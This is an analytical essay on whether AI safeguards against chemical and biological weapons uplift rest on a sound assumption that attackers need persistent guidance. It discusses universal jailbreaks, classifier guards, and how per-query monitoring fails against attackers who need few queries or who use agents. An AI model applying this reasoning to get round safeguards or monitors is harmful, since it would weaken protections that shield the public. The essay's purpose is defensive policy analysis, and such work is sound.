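# How much help a weapon-maker needs from an AI: persistent guidance, single answers and the safeguards each calls for

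## Weapons uplift, safeguards and the claims a safety case makes

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents arguing that their safeguards keep the models from helping anyone make a chemical or biological weapon. The argument depends largely on how much help a weapon-maker would need. A novice with a general science degree might return to a model for two months, asking what to do next, describing what went wrong and asking again. A safeguard that cuts him off every few days may be enough to make his project fail. The same safeguard is useless against a professionally trained person who has done most of the work and lacks one answer, if that answer gets through.

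The novice depends on *persistent guidance*, which is help from a model over dozens of queries and weeks or months. The trained person wants *brief guidance*, which is complete after one answer, a few answers or one session. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its public case for its safeguards on the assumption that attackers need persistent guidance, so its documents are a good place to see how the assumption enters the argument and how much of the argument depends on it.

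### The terms

*Uplift* is how much an AI model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with the other tools they have. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives little uplift, however alarming its answers look. The comparison needs a fixed baseline, because a developer could otherwise measure each model against the one before it and find only a small increase every time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets the baseline at 2023 in a footnote. It counts the harm that highly capable AI adds to a world where attackers had only the sorts of tools available that year.

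A *novice* here means someone who knows some science. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), part of the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, is concerned with people who have "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A *threat model* describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what help they need.

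Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model to give answers its safeguards should block, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that publicly known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most models of the day. Developers can therefore add a *classifier guard*, a separate model that reads inputs and outputs in real time and blocks those that match a forbidden use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company made its own guards. It sorted uses of its models into prohibited, permissible but relevant to the threat, and clearly permissible, then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models to tell them apart. At launch these guards covered only biological weapons, although the policy behind them also mentioned chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

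Testers who want to know what a model could do for an attacker often use a *helpful-only model*, a version without safeguards. Anthropic writes in its policy that jailbreaks and theft of the model are both possible, so tests should not let refusals hide an ability that an attacker might reach anyway. The helpful-only model also provides a baseline for judging jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model's answer is vaguer or less correct than the helpful-only model's answer to the same question, the attacker has lost some of the model's help by using the jailbreak.

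### Four claims in a chain

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) credits safety-case methods as the inspiration for the way the company began, in 2024, to judge its models' capabilities and the adequacy of its safeguards. A safety case about misuse comes down to four claims:

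1. Without safeguards, the model could significantly help an attacker.
2. Attackers need help of a certain kind and in a certain amount.
3. The safeguards deny them that help.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.

A safety case begins by conceding that the model is dangerous, because a developer who could show that the model gives no significant help would not need the rest of the case. Under Version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would treat a model as having passed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. It did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic explained at the time that it had not determined that the model needed the stronger safeguards, but could no longer rule this out, so it switched them on as a precaution.

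The four claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Tests on helpful-only models provide evidence of what the model could do. For the claim that the safeguards hold, Anthropic relies on automated tests and on red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system to find its weaknesses. The claim about what attackers need rests mostly on expert judgement. Anthropic consulted the firm Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, among others, and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It published only a summary of the resulting threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, which is a sensible precaution. As a result, outsiders can inspect the red-teaming figures but have little means of checking the account of attackers used to decide which figures matter.

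Which figures matter depends on what kind of help we think attackers need. Suppose a red-teamer finds a jailbreak that produces one excellent answer and then stops working. Someone who thinks attackers need persistent guidance can count this as a success for the safeguards, since nobody could run a two-month project on it, but someone worried about brief guidance has to count it as a breach.

Developers sometimes say explicitly that their safety arguments depend on threat modelling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out the company's argument about misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, one of which is that the threat modelling is sufficient. A safety case about misuse depends on that claim just as much.

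### The uplift model and the attack model

The claim about what attackers need has two parts. An *uplift model* describes how much help an attacker needs and over what period. An *attack model* describes how the attacker gets past the safeguards to obtain that help.

Anthropic starts with its uplift model, which is that non-experts need "substantial and persistent guidance", with dozens of queries over weeks if not months, because the work is long and difficult. Its attack model follows from this. A person who needs dozens of good answers needs a jailbreak that is *universal*, meaning that it works for most questions in a domain rather than just one, and *capability-preserving*, meaning that the answers stay as detailed and correct as those of an unguarded model. Anthropic calls a jailbreak with both properties a "highly effective universal jailbreak". Both properties are matters of degree,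 Anthropic notes, and the more of each a jailbreak has, the more uplift it gives.

A developer who changes the uplift model has to change the attack model too, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a jailbreak works on one question in ten. A novice with sixty questions can expect about six answers, but he can't choose which six. The trained person with one question has a one-in-ten chance of getting an answer, and if he fails he can try a different jailbreak on the same question. So a jailbreak that looked too narrow to worry about under one uplift model may become the main concern under another.

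Anthropic "provisionally excluded" from its primary analysis threats that involve no sustained interaction with a model over weeks to months, though it does not deny that brief guidance could be dangerous. It believes its safeguards also reduce these risks, because the classifiers are meant to block every use of concern, short or long, but it concedes that this reduction is harder to be sure of.

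### "Persistent attempts to misuse"

Anthropic wrote the safeguards report to show that it had met a requirement of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 of the policy paired *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous, with the safeguards each one required. The CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, which included a security standard to protect against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and a deployment standard to protect against misuse by users.

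For the deployment standard, Anthropic undertook to evaluate whether its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Seven criteria spelled this out:

- **Threat modelling:** make a compelling case that the company has sufficiently mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse.
- **Defence in depth:** build several layers, each of which can catch what an earlier one missed.
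- **Red-teaming:** demonstrate that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to "consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, relative to other available tools.
- **Rapid remediation:** find and repair jailbreaks and other breaches promptly enough that they do not meaningfully increase that ability.
- **Monitoring:** say in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk.
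- **Trusted users:** set conditions for giving vetted users a version with reduced safeguards.
- **Third-party environments:** document how models on partners' platforms will meet the same criteria.

The standard uses "persistent" to describe the *attempts*, while the safeguards report uses it to describe the *guidance*. A person who spent fifty hours attacking a model to extract one answer would be making persistent attempts to obtain brief guidance. Read literally, the standard's overall target covers this case. The red-teaming criterion suggests otherwise, since someone who gets a single answer has hardly elicited information "consistently". The standard sets no number of answers or weeks, so the dozens of queries come from Anthropic's reading of the danger, not from the standard itself.

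### Significant obstacles instead of a numerical target

The standard sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum yearly probability of an attack, because Anthropic saw no sound basis for one. Anthropic considered it "uncertain and not yet empirically established" whether AI can help individuals make and use such weapons at all, and there were no solid real-world statistics from which to estimate the risk or the expected damage. It adopted a largely qualitative test, which required it to identify the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain and deploy these weapons, and to put significant obstacles in those paths.

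Anthropic acknowledged that one could read its policy more strictly, as a duty to guard against every path to harm or to stop the likely ones with complete certainty. It did not adopt that reading because the policy already had provisions for monitoring and rapid repair, which would make little sense if the safeguards were never supposed to fail. The policy also called for "proportional" and "iterative" risk management, and extreme restrictions would impose burdens out of proportion to their benefits. Anthropic added that when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and usable by almost anyone, and it had promised to change that.

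In the safeguards report's one numerical forecast, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. To turn this into a probability of harm, we would need to know how many people are trying to cause it, how much a few days of access would help them and how often they would succeed anyway, and nobody has good data on these.

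The qualitative reading is defensible, since a precise target built on guesses would only look rigorous. But it relies heavily on the developer's ranking of the paths. Once Anthropic judges a path to be less likely than the ones it has focused on, the standard no longer requires strong assurance against it. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is lower where relatively small amounts of help, such as brief guidance, would suffice. It considers such threats less likely but is uncertain about that judgement. If the uplift model is wrong, Anthropic could therefore meet its own standard while leaving an important path open.

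### From CBRN-3 to CB-1

The labels have since changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI Safety Levels began as the mitigations that Anthropic required of itself at each level of capability, along with a commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026.

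In that version the successor to CBRN-3 is CB-1, a threshold for "non-novel chemical/biological weapons production" (CB-2 covers novel weapons). Anthropic kept the old description almost word for word, including the reference to basic technical backgrounds, but dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and added that the weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives the same definition of CB-1 and reports that the model has probably crossed the threshold.

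ASL-3 has no such successor. The name now refers to protections that already exist, which Anthropic treats as a minimum. It has committed to maintaining or improving them, with classifier guards at least as robust as its first ones, and it still tests them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bug bounties, or paid searches for jailbreaks, that it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers. For future levels of capability, Anthropic has given up fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid", and instead asks what argument a developer should be able to make.

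For CB-1, the test is a "strong argument" that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights will significantly raise the odds of a lone user or a fairly small team causing a catastrophe. The wording does not exempt trained people, so it covers a trained person who lacks one answer. Anthropic recommends the test for the whole industry and expects to meet it continuously, but does not guarantee that it will. The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable has also changed. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now promises to report the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

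The assumption about persistent guidance remains after the rewrite, though it is less visible. Anthropic expects the strong argument to require a case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". An attacker who needs two months of help has to circumvent them in that way, but a single successful jailbreak is enough for an attacker who needs only one answer.

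## Persistent guidance: the assumption of dozens of queries over weeks

Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 and its first Risk Report under the rewritten policy, published in February 2026, are both based on the assumption that a non-expert who wants to make a weapon has to return to the model dozens of times over weeks or months. The wording differs between the two reports, and some of the differences affect how much Anthropic is claiming.

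| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | "weeks to months" | "months", for biological processes |
| What non-experts need | They "will need" persistent guidance | They "would likely need" it |
| Treatment of brief help | "provisionally excluded" from the primary analysis | Jailbreaks that work only briefly are "less concerning" |
| What sustained advice is better than | "a shorter interaction" | "a single interaction" |
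| If the assumption is wrong | Safeguards still give "significant risk reduction" | They still give "meaningful risk reduction" |

"Would likely need" allows for a non-expert who succeeds with less. In 2025 Anthropic compared sustained advice with any shorter interaction, but in 2026 it compared it only with a single interaction, so the later text doesn't cover someone who uses a model for four or five sessions over a long project. Anthropic has also dropped the sentence that provisionally excluded brief help, and now calls persistent guidance a "core assumption" that shapes which attacks it prioritises. The analysis has changed little despite the milder wording, since Anthropic lists eight routes to misuse, one of them redacted, and introduces them all as ways of getting persistent help.

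The February text also ties the length of the project to biological work, although the threshold covers chemical weapons too. Anthropic puts chemical weapons second because an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, and others could detect him before he got there. This may justify worrying less about chemical weapons, but it doesn't show whether someone making one would need dozens of answers.

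Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. According to a long review by the blogger thezvi (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic still thinks that sustained interaction with a model raises the risk more than a single interaction does. A further reason appears to be that the models' "poor strategic judgment" makes it unlikely that anyone could get much out of one exchange. The review discusses known and novel weapons together, so this reasoning may apply mainly to novel ones. In the later system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports using the same biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5.

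The ranking of long help above short help therefore still held in August, but the appeal to poor judgement supports it differently. Poor strategic judgement is a weakness of current models that developers are trying to remove, whereas the length of a biological project depends on biology and the attacker.

### The argument in premises

Neither the 2025 nor the February 2026 document sets out the reasoning step by step. Filled in, it runs roughly like this:

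1. Making such a weapon takes weeks to months.
2. During that time a non-expert meets problems that he cannot list beforehand.
3. Each problem calls for expert advice when it arises.
4. He therefore needs reliable access to an adviser throughout the project.

Anthropic states the length of the project and the need for reliable access. The two steps in between are reconstructed from its phrase "sustained and iterative advice", but the conclusion depends on something like them.

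The length of the project is the least controversial part of the assumption. Anthropic supports it only by observing that making biological weapons is complex, and does not estimate how long any stage takes. Even someone who worries about brief guidance can accept that the project is long, since an attacker who gets all his help on the first day may still have months of work ahead.

It is also plausible that a novice will run into problems he did not foresee, though the published support is thin. Anthropic admits it is uncertain who the attackers would be and how skilled they are. It also reports that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the ability to turn theory into practice. If practical skill matters a lot, a novice will get stuck more often, but written advice from a model will also help him less often.

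The need for advice at the moment a problem arises is harder to establish. Anthropic concentrates on chemical and biological weapons because knowledge can speed up their development much more than that of radiological or nuclear weapons, where access to materials is the main obstacle. But that doesn't mean the advice has to arrive when the problem does. A sufficiently good model might list in advance many of the problems a novice can't foresee, and he can look up some of the rest elsewhere. The better the model's strategic judgement, the fewer unexpected problems he has to bring back to it.

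How strongly this supports a need for reliable access depends on whether the problems arise one at a time or can be foreseen. Suppose that a working jailbreak is available on one day in ten, which is within Anthropic's 2025 forecast, and that each day is independent of the others. A novice who gets stuck then waits nine days on average before he can ask for help. If he gets stuck thirty times, one problem after another, he spends about 270 days waiting. If he could write down all thirty questions at the start, one day of access would be enough. Real jailbreaks would probably stay open for several days running and then close for a long time, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show that the argument holds only if his later questions depend on the results of his earlier work. Otherwise, patchy access is an inconvenience he can plan around.

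### What the experts contributed

Anthropic cites its consultations with Deloitte and SecureBio and a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum as outside support. In 2025 it assumed that attackers need persistent guidance and that they pursue the kinds of weapon its classifiers cover. Based on expert consultation, it judged these assumptions "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk". In February 2026 it named the same advisers, but its discussion of persistent guidance no longer included that estimate.

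The experts' views are not public, and Anthropic warned that its published summary was not a full explanation or defence of the threat models. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the experts were asked how much help an attacker needs, or only which weapons deserve most attention, and they cannot tell whether the experts agreed. Publishing an estimate of how many people were asked and how far their answers diverged would reveal little sensitive information.

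The advice is also not fully independent of the rest of the safety case. Deloitte's staff graded a trial of the models' usefulness in planning and probed the models themselves, and SecureBio helped to develop some of the other tests. So the same two organisations inform both the claim that the model could help and the claim about what help an attacker needs. If they both misunderstand how novices fail, the error could affect both claims.

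### Benefiting more and needing

Anthropic focuses on long-term help, arguing that an attacker with months to spend is far more likely to benefit from sustained advice than from a short exchange. To justify leaving brief help out of the main analysis, Anthropic would also have to show that it adds little compared with no help at all.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice succeeds 1% of the time alone, 4% with brief guidance and 20% with persistent guidance. Suppose also that safeguards limit persistent guidance to 1% of attackers, while another 30% obtain brief guidance. Averaged over all attackers, persistent guidance adds 0.19 percentage points to the chance of success and brief guidance adds 0.9. Because the safeguards work well against persistent guidance, most of the risk that AI still adds comes from brief guidance, which the main analysis left out.

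The result depends on the 4%, and so on how much a short exchange adds to what an attacker could do anyway. If brief guidance raised the novice's chance of success only from 1% to 1.1%, it would contribute 0.03 points, and Anthropic would be right to give it little attention. Anthropic says it is "not in a position to have a confident view" on whether non-experts could gain a lot in a short time, for example from a plan made in one session.

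thezvi reaches a similar objection from the way such projects fail. An attacker may face only one bottleneck, or a small fixed set of them, and one interaction might do a lot to clear it. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that sustained interaction probably raises the risk more, but calls the appeal to poor strategic judgement a confusion, because it presumes that the attacker lacks a strategy when he may lack a technique or a particular piece of knowledge. This seems right for an attacker who already has a workable plan. It has less force against Anthropic's novice, who probably doesn't know which bottleneck he faces until he reaches it, and who may meet another one afterwards.

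As Anthropic words it, the assumption is about non-experts. For novel weapons, Anthropic instead considers an attacker with moderate resources and perhaps a team backed by experts. We can infer little about what such a team would need from a novice's need for constant advice.

Anthropic can fairly reply to some of this that its exclusion was only provisional, and that it listed the length of access needed for uplift among the things it watches. In 2025 it said that if it learned of a change that could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. It also planned to reassess the whole argument at least once a year. The February report still lists the length of access among the things to watch, but the list no longer comes with the 30-day deadline.

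It is also practical to start with long projects, because making universal jailbreaks scarce was a well-defined engineering problem, while Anthropic noted that some of the less likely routes would be far harder to guard against. But the difficulty of guarding against those routes is not evidence that the risk from them is small.

The reply's weak point is that it is vague about how Anthropic would learn that its provisional assumption about the length of access is wrong. Anthropic expects to learn about public jailbreaks from its bug bounty and threat intelligence work, but it names no source for the length of access and says only that it will consider significant changes. Ordinary monitoring is unlikely to reveal such a change, because a person who got what he needed in one afternoon leaves only a short record. An experiment could compare people who have one session with people who keep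 their access, but neither list includes one.

### An earlier version that counted queries

The assumption predates Anthropic's documents. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, a post from the days of Claude 2 and GPT-4, asked how a company could prevent catastrophic misuse if its models remained easy to jailbreak. The author pictured a small team without top experts getting stuck while trying to make a weapon. He offered Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, as a possible example. A model would help such a team by supplying advice that human experts would refuse to give.

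He assumed that the team would need the equivalent of "many hours of advice" rather than five minutes, and at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands. He could not see how a model would answer a very broad and difficult question well at the first attempt, so some back-and-forth seemed necessary. He was not a biosecurity expert and said he did not know whether the assumption was appropriate.

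The countermeasures were based on the assumption that a weapon-maker would need dozens of queries over weeks. The company would remove sensitive biology from its main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to users who proved their identity. Several automated monitors would score the traffic, and human experts would examine the most suspicious part. The company would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism and refer them to the FBI. A jailbreak that worked once would gain a weapon-maker little, because he would need to keep using it unnoticed.

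If monitoring catches each dangerous query with probability *q*, and an attacker needs *n* queries, the chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The post takes *q* as 5% and *n* as 100, so monitoring that misses 95% of dangerous queries would still catch 99.4% of attackers.

The same monitor does much worse as the number of queries falls. It catches 71% of attackers who need two dozen queries, 40% of those who need ten and 5% of those who need one. To catch 99.4% of attackers, it would have to flag about 19% of their queries if they needed two dozen, and 99.4% if they needed only one. The formula treats every query as an independent chance to catch the attacker. But someone with a reliable way of fooling the monitors could use it a hundred times, and the author recognised that his scheme would then fail. He hoped that nobody could find one without making enough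 failed attempts to be banned first.

Even a 99.4% chance of detection may be too low if many people try, since one of more than 200 attackers might well escape detection. The author therefore proposed that if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts using the company's models, the company would have to make detection much more reliable or shut the biology service down.

In the post, every extra query is another chance to catch the attacker, but Anthropic treats the need for many queries as a reason to concentrate on jailbreaks that keep working across questions. It relies more on blocking answers than on identifying the person who asked. In February 2026 it reported that it had de-emphasised its offline monitoring, which it had not found actionable enough to prioritise.

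The two versions also differ on quantity. Anthropic's figure is dozens of queries and the post's is hundreds, but neither source derives its figure from a count of the problems a novice would meet. A footnote to *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* discusses a different threat, a model that is dangerous because it occasionally gives a very good answer. Such a model might supply a strong high-level idea or work like a much better search engine, and the footnote puts the number of queries needed at 1 to 30. The author doubts that this would help much, but writes that it "might be a crux". Two dozen queries would thus count as few in the post and as persistent guidance for Anthropic.

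A commenter on the post argued that once models surpass human experts in some relevant field, a handful of queries that get past the defences might be dangerous, and a broad request might get a useful answer on the first attempt. A respondent accepted this but suggested that such models might arrive only after AI had transformed the world. The respondent made an exception for specialised systems that design drugs, viruses or proteins and could do much of the work end to end, and suggested having a person screen every request to them.

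## Small amounts of guidance: who might need only a few answers

People who worry about brief guidance have different attackers in mind. One asks for a fact that is in any textbook. Another gets a complete plan in one session and carries it out without the model. A third is a trained person who is missing one step. A fourth gives one instruction to an AI agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task by itself, and leaves it running for hours. All four send few queries, but they differ greatly in what they already have and in what the model adds to their other sources.

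### A fact that is easy to find

Most people who ask an AI for a commonly available fact are students or curious readers. An attacker could get the same answer from a search engine, so the AI provides almost no uplift.

When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it aimed to stop its models from helping with "extended, end-to-end" weapons work in a way that adds to what people can do without language models. It did not aim to block single pieces of commonly available information, though it noted that the safeguards might sometimes do so incidentally. This seems right, since blocking these answers would inconvenience honest users without keeping anything from an attacker.

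The exclusion covers only commonly available facts, so a single fact that is hard to find is still a concern. The classifiers are meant to block such an answer, but Anthropic wrote that it did not aim to defend against jailbreaks that aren't universal. A person who wants one rare answer needs only a jailbreak that works on his question, and that is probably what he would use.

How available a fact is also depends on who is looking for it. A fact may be public but sit in a specialist journal, next to several claims that contradict it. An expert would recognise the correct claim, while a novice may not know there is anything to look for. A model that picks it out gives the novice information he did not get from a search engine.

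### A plan made in one session

The person most likely to want a full plan is a novice with a general science degree, some money and months to spend. Published sources may contain much of what he needs, but he would still have to choose between routes, put the work in order and work out where novices usually fail, so a good plan would help him a lot. Once he has the plan, he no longer needs the model, so fixing the jailbreak or banning his account a week later wouldn't stop him from using it.

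Anthropic admits that it is unsure whether this could work and that it is less confident in its safeguards if it can. For it to work, the model would have to get the plan nearly all right at the first attempt, and the novice would have to be able to carry it out with nobody to ask.

A novice who can't correct a model's errors needs the model to be highly accurate. Suppose that his plan has 40 steps and that an error in any of them ruins the project. If the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the whole plan is correct 13% of the time. At 99%, this rises to 67%. If he can correct half of the errors, the 95% model gives him a workable plan 36% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real plans tolerate some mistakes and the mistakes probably cluster in the hardest steps. But they suggest that a fairly small improvement in accuracy could turn a plan that usually fails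 into one that usually works.

Some evidence suggests that models were not yet that accurate in early 2026. Experts who spent two days probing Claude Opus 4.6 on ideas for novel weapons noted overconfidence, invented citations and poor judgement about which ideas were valuable. These weaknesses may matter less in a plan for a known weapon, which requires less originality. But a novice would struggle to notice an invented citation, and under this plan he doesn't come back to ask about it.

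Whether he could carry out the plan depends on how much of the work can be learned from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, years before anyone could ask a language model for help. This is evidence that a determined person can do difficult practical work without an AI adviser. But it is a single case, involving an explosive rather than a pathogen, and it was chosen because the man succeeded. It doesn't tell us how many people tried something similar and gave up.

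If Brent and McKelvey are right, the argument for persistence is weaker, because a novice with a written plan will get further before he gets stuck.

Someone can also ask forty questions in a single afternoon. That matches the dozens of queries Anthropic associates with persistent guidance, but they aren't spread over weeks. He can clear up anything confusing in the plan, but he can't ask about the results of an experiment he hasn't done yet.

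### One missing step

The trained person may be a professional biologist or chemist who has laboratory experience and equipment and has already done most of the work. It is hard to say how much one answer adds to his other sources, because the training that lets him use the answer also helps him find it elsewhere.

Suppose a trained person is missing one step and has a 50% chance of succeeding once he gets past it. A correct answer from a model raises his overall chance from 45% to 50% if he would get past the step unaided nine times in ten, but from 5% to 50% if he would do so only one time in ten. So the danger is greatest where he can't find the step in the literature but a model can supply it. Such steps may be rare for known weapons, but he may not dare to ask a colleague, who could report him.

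He can also recognise some errors, discard them and ask again, so a jailbreak that makes the model's answers less reliable hinders him less than it would a novice.

According to thezvi, Anthropic presumed in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI would make little difference to well-resourced attackers who want a known weapon, since they could make one anyway. thezvi mostly rejects this, arguing that making the task much easier still matters and that a well-resourced group is almost by definition one that could do the job. The objection seems stronger for an individual professional than for a state programme, because the professional has the skill but perhaps not the time or the colleagues, and so may be able to make the weapon only in principle.

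He also falls between Anthropic's weapons thresholds, since he is more skilled than the people CB-1 describes and has fewer resources than the teams CB-2 describes. In practice, the CB-1 safeguards also hinder him, because the classifiers assess what a user asks, whatever his training. But a developer that tests only for help to novices and large programmes could overlook a model that supplies what he lacks. Real cases would show how often such people turn to a model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among its seven areas.

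### One instruction to an agent

An agent's user could be a novice or an expert. He needs to be able to describe what he wants and, ideally, to tell whether he got it. A chatbot advises him on how to do a piece of work, whereas an agent can search the literature, write and run code, compare the results and give him the finished product. If he lacks the skill to do that work himself, an agent may help him far more than any single answer would.

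Anthropic's February report describes Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. On six computational biology tasks that required tools and several steps of reasoning, the model passed the lower of two thresholds on all six and the upper one on three. On two longer virology tasks, which test whether a model can complete a process from end to end, Claude models scored 0.89 and 0.91 against a threshold of 0.8.

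Both virology scores allow five attempts, so they overstate what the models would achieve from one instruction. If 0.91 is the share of items on which at least one of five attempts succeeded, a single attempt's success rate could be as low as about 38%. An expert could run the agent five times and pick out the good result, but a novice might not recognize it.

One instruction to an AI agent can now start work that once took a person dozens of queries. This suggests that the number of queries no longer measures the amount of help. When Anthropic explained the persistence assumption in February, it counted queries and weeks and did not discuss agents.

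Suppose a novice's project would once have taken sixty queries: forty to find published work, compare options and do calculations, and twenty about things that went wrong in the laboratory. An agent can now do the work behind the first forty in one run, so he sends twenty-one queries. That is almost two-thirds fewer, though he gets at least as much help as before. He still needs access for months, because the agent can't diagnose a failed experiment until he has run it and reported the result. The argument that he needs persistent guidance therefore still holds for the laboratory work, but no longer for the planning and desk research.

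Before agents, an attacker who sent a long list of queries had put in a lot of effort, given the safeguards many chances to stop him, and received a lot of help. With an agent, he can get a lot of help with little effort, though the safeguards still have many chances to stop him. A classifier guard will check each step of the agent's run, so one instruction may give it hundreds of chances to block the work. The jailbreak has to keep working through all of those steps, across many different subtasks, which makes it close to a universal jailbreak. But it only has to last an afternoon, so a developer that fixes the vulnerability the next morning is too late.

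*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* measured help in both queries and hours of expert work. Hours would now be the better measure, because an agent run that replaces forty hours of skilled work counts the same as forty hours of conversation. This measure is harder to apply, though, since a developer can count queries in its logs but has to estimate hours. It also gives an hour of routine work the same weight as an hour with one of the few people who understand a problem.

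### CB-2 and the scarce expert

Anthropic's threshold for more capable attackers, CB-2, now measures a model's help by the expert the model replaces. The company's policy had no separate threshold for such attackers until March 2025, when, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), it added one for models that could substantially raise the abilities of moderately resourced state programmes. CB-2 replaced that threshold in the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic changed CB-2's wording three months later, and the newer text is still in force in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

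| | February 2026 | Since May 26, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "significantly help" attackers | "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
| Who the attackers are | For example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| What they achieve | They create or obtain the weapon and deploy it | They complete the whole path from design to deployment, which would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist |
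| Possible harm | "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic says in footnotes that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and it again uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline. It says it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

There is a fair case for the new wording, because "significantly help" is vague. Any model that speeds up reading and brainstorming could be said to help a research team significantly. The experts who probed Claude Opus 4.6 called it a useful force multiplier for the speed and breadth of research, yet Anthropic judged that it did not meet the old threshold. It is more definite to ask whether a team could manage without a particular kind of specialist, even if nobody can test that directly.

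Critics mainly complain that other kinds of help no longer count. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's system card, thezvi objects that Anthropic now treats the lack of a top specialist as the only bottleneck that matters and presumes that making a novel pathogen requires such a specialist. A team that already has a specialist could use a model to work several times faster or to solve a problem the specialist could not, and neither would clearly count as replacing the specialist. In the later review of the August report, thezvi calls substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario.

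thezvi also calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and therefore a weakening of the policy. "Strictly" goes too far, because Anthropic lowered the bar for harm while raising the bar for help. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 would count now, whereas the February wording required something far worse. On the kind of help, though, thezvi is right, and this part of the change seems to have mattered more in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's position in August as being that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold. Significant uplift is very close to what the old wording asked for. We can't be sure that the models would have crossed the old threshold, given the "may" and the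 higher bar for harm, but Anthropic would have found it much harder to say that they had not.

The timing also drew criticism. The new wording took effect on May 26, two days before the date on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8. thezvi notes that Anthropic correctly called the change a revision in the policy but called it a clarification in the system card. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also objects to the testing. Anthropic did not run some kinds of new evaluations on Opus 4.8 because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos, which it had already tested. The post points out that Opus 4.8 beat Mythos on two chemical and biological evaluations, results that Anthropic discounted, and questions whether old tests are enough when the threshold has changed. Anthropic could reasonably reuse old results if they show whether a model can replace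 a specialist, but tests designed to detect significant help may not show that.

The wording matters because a higher threshold can delay wider protections. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifier guards to all the uses that matter for novel weapons, partly because wider blocking could hold back useful research. It now plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses for models that reach CB-2. Anthropic is free to act earlier, and to some extent it has. thezvi describes its biological classifiers after the release of Claude Mythos 5 as "draconian" and expects AI companies to respond to an obvious danger even when a model has not technically crossed the threshold. This is somewhat reassuring about Anthropic's conduct, but it means outsiders have to rely more on the company's judgement than on its published rule.

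### Skill and the quantity of help

We can't predict how much help an attacker wants just by knowing how skilled he is. An expert programme may have more use for a model than any novice. Anthropic compares the role of AI in novel weapons to that of a team of world-class experts who assist with hypotheses, design and repeated revision. That is persistent guidance for highly skilled people, and it could go on for months. At another time, the same programme might be stuck on one problem and need only one answer.

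An experienced team can tell a model's good ideas from its implausible ones, so it may get more from one long list of ideas than a novice would from weeks of conversation.

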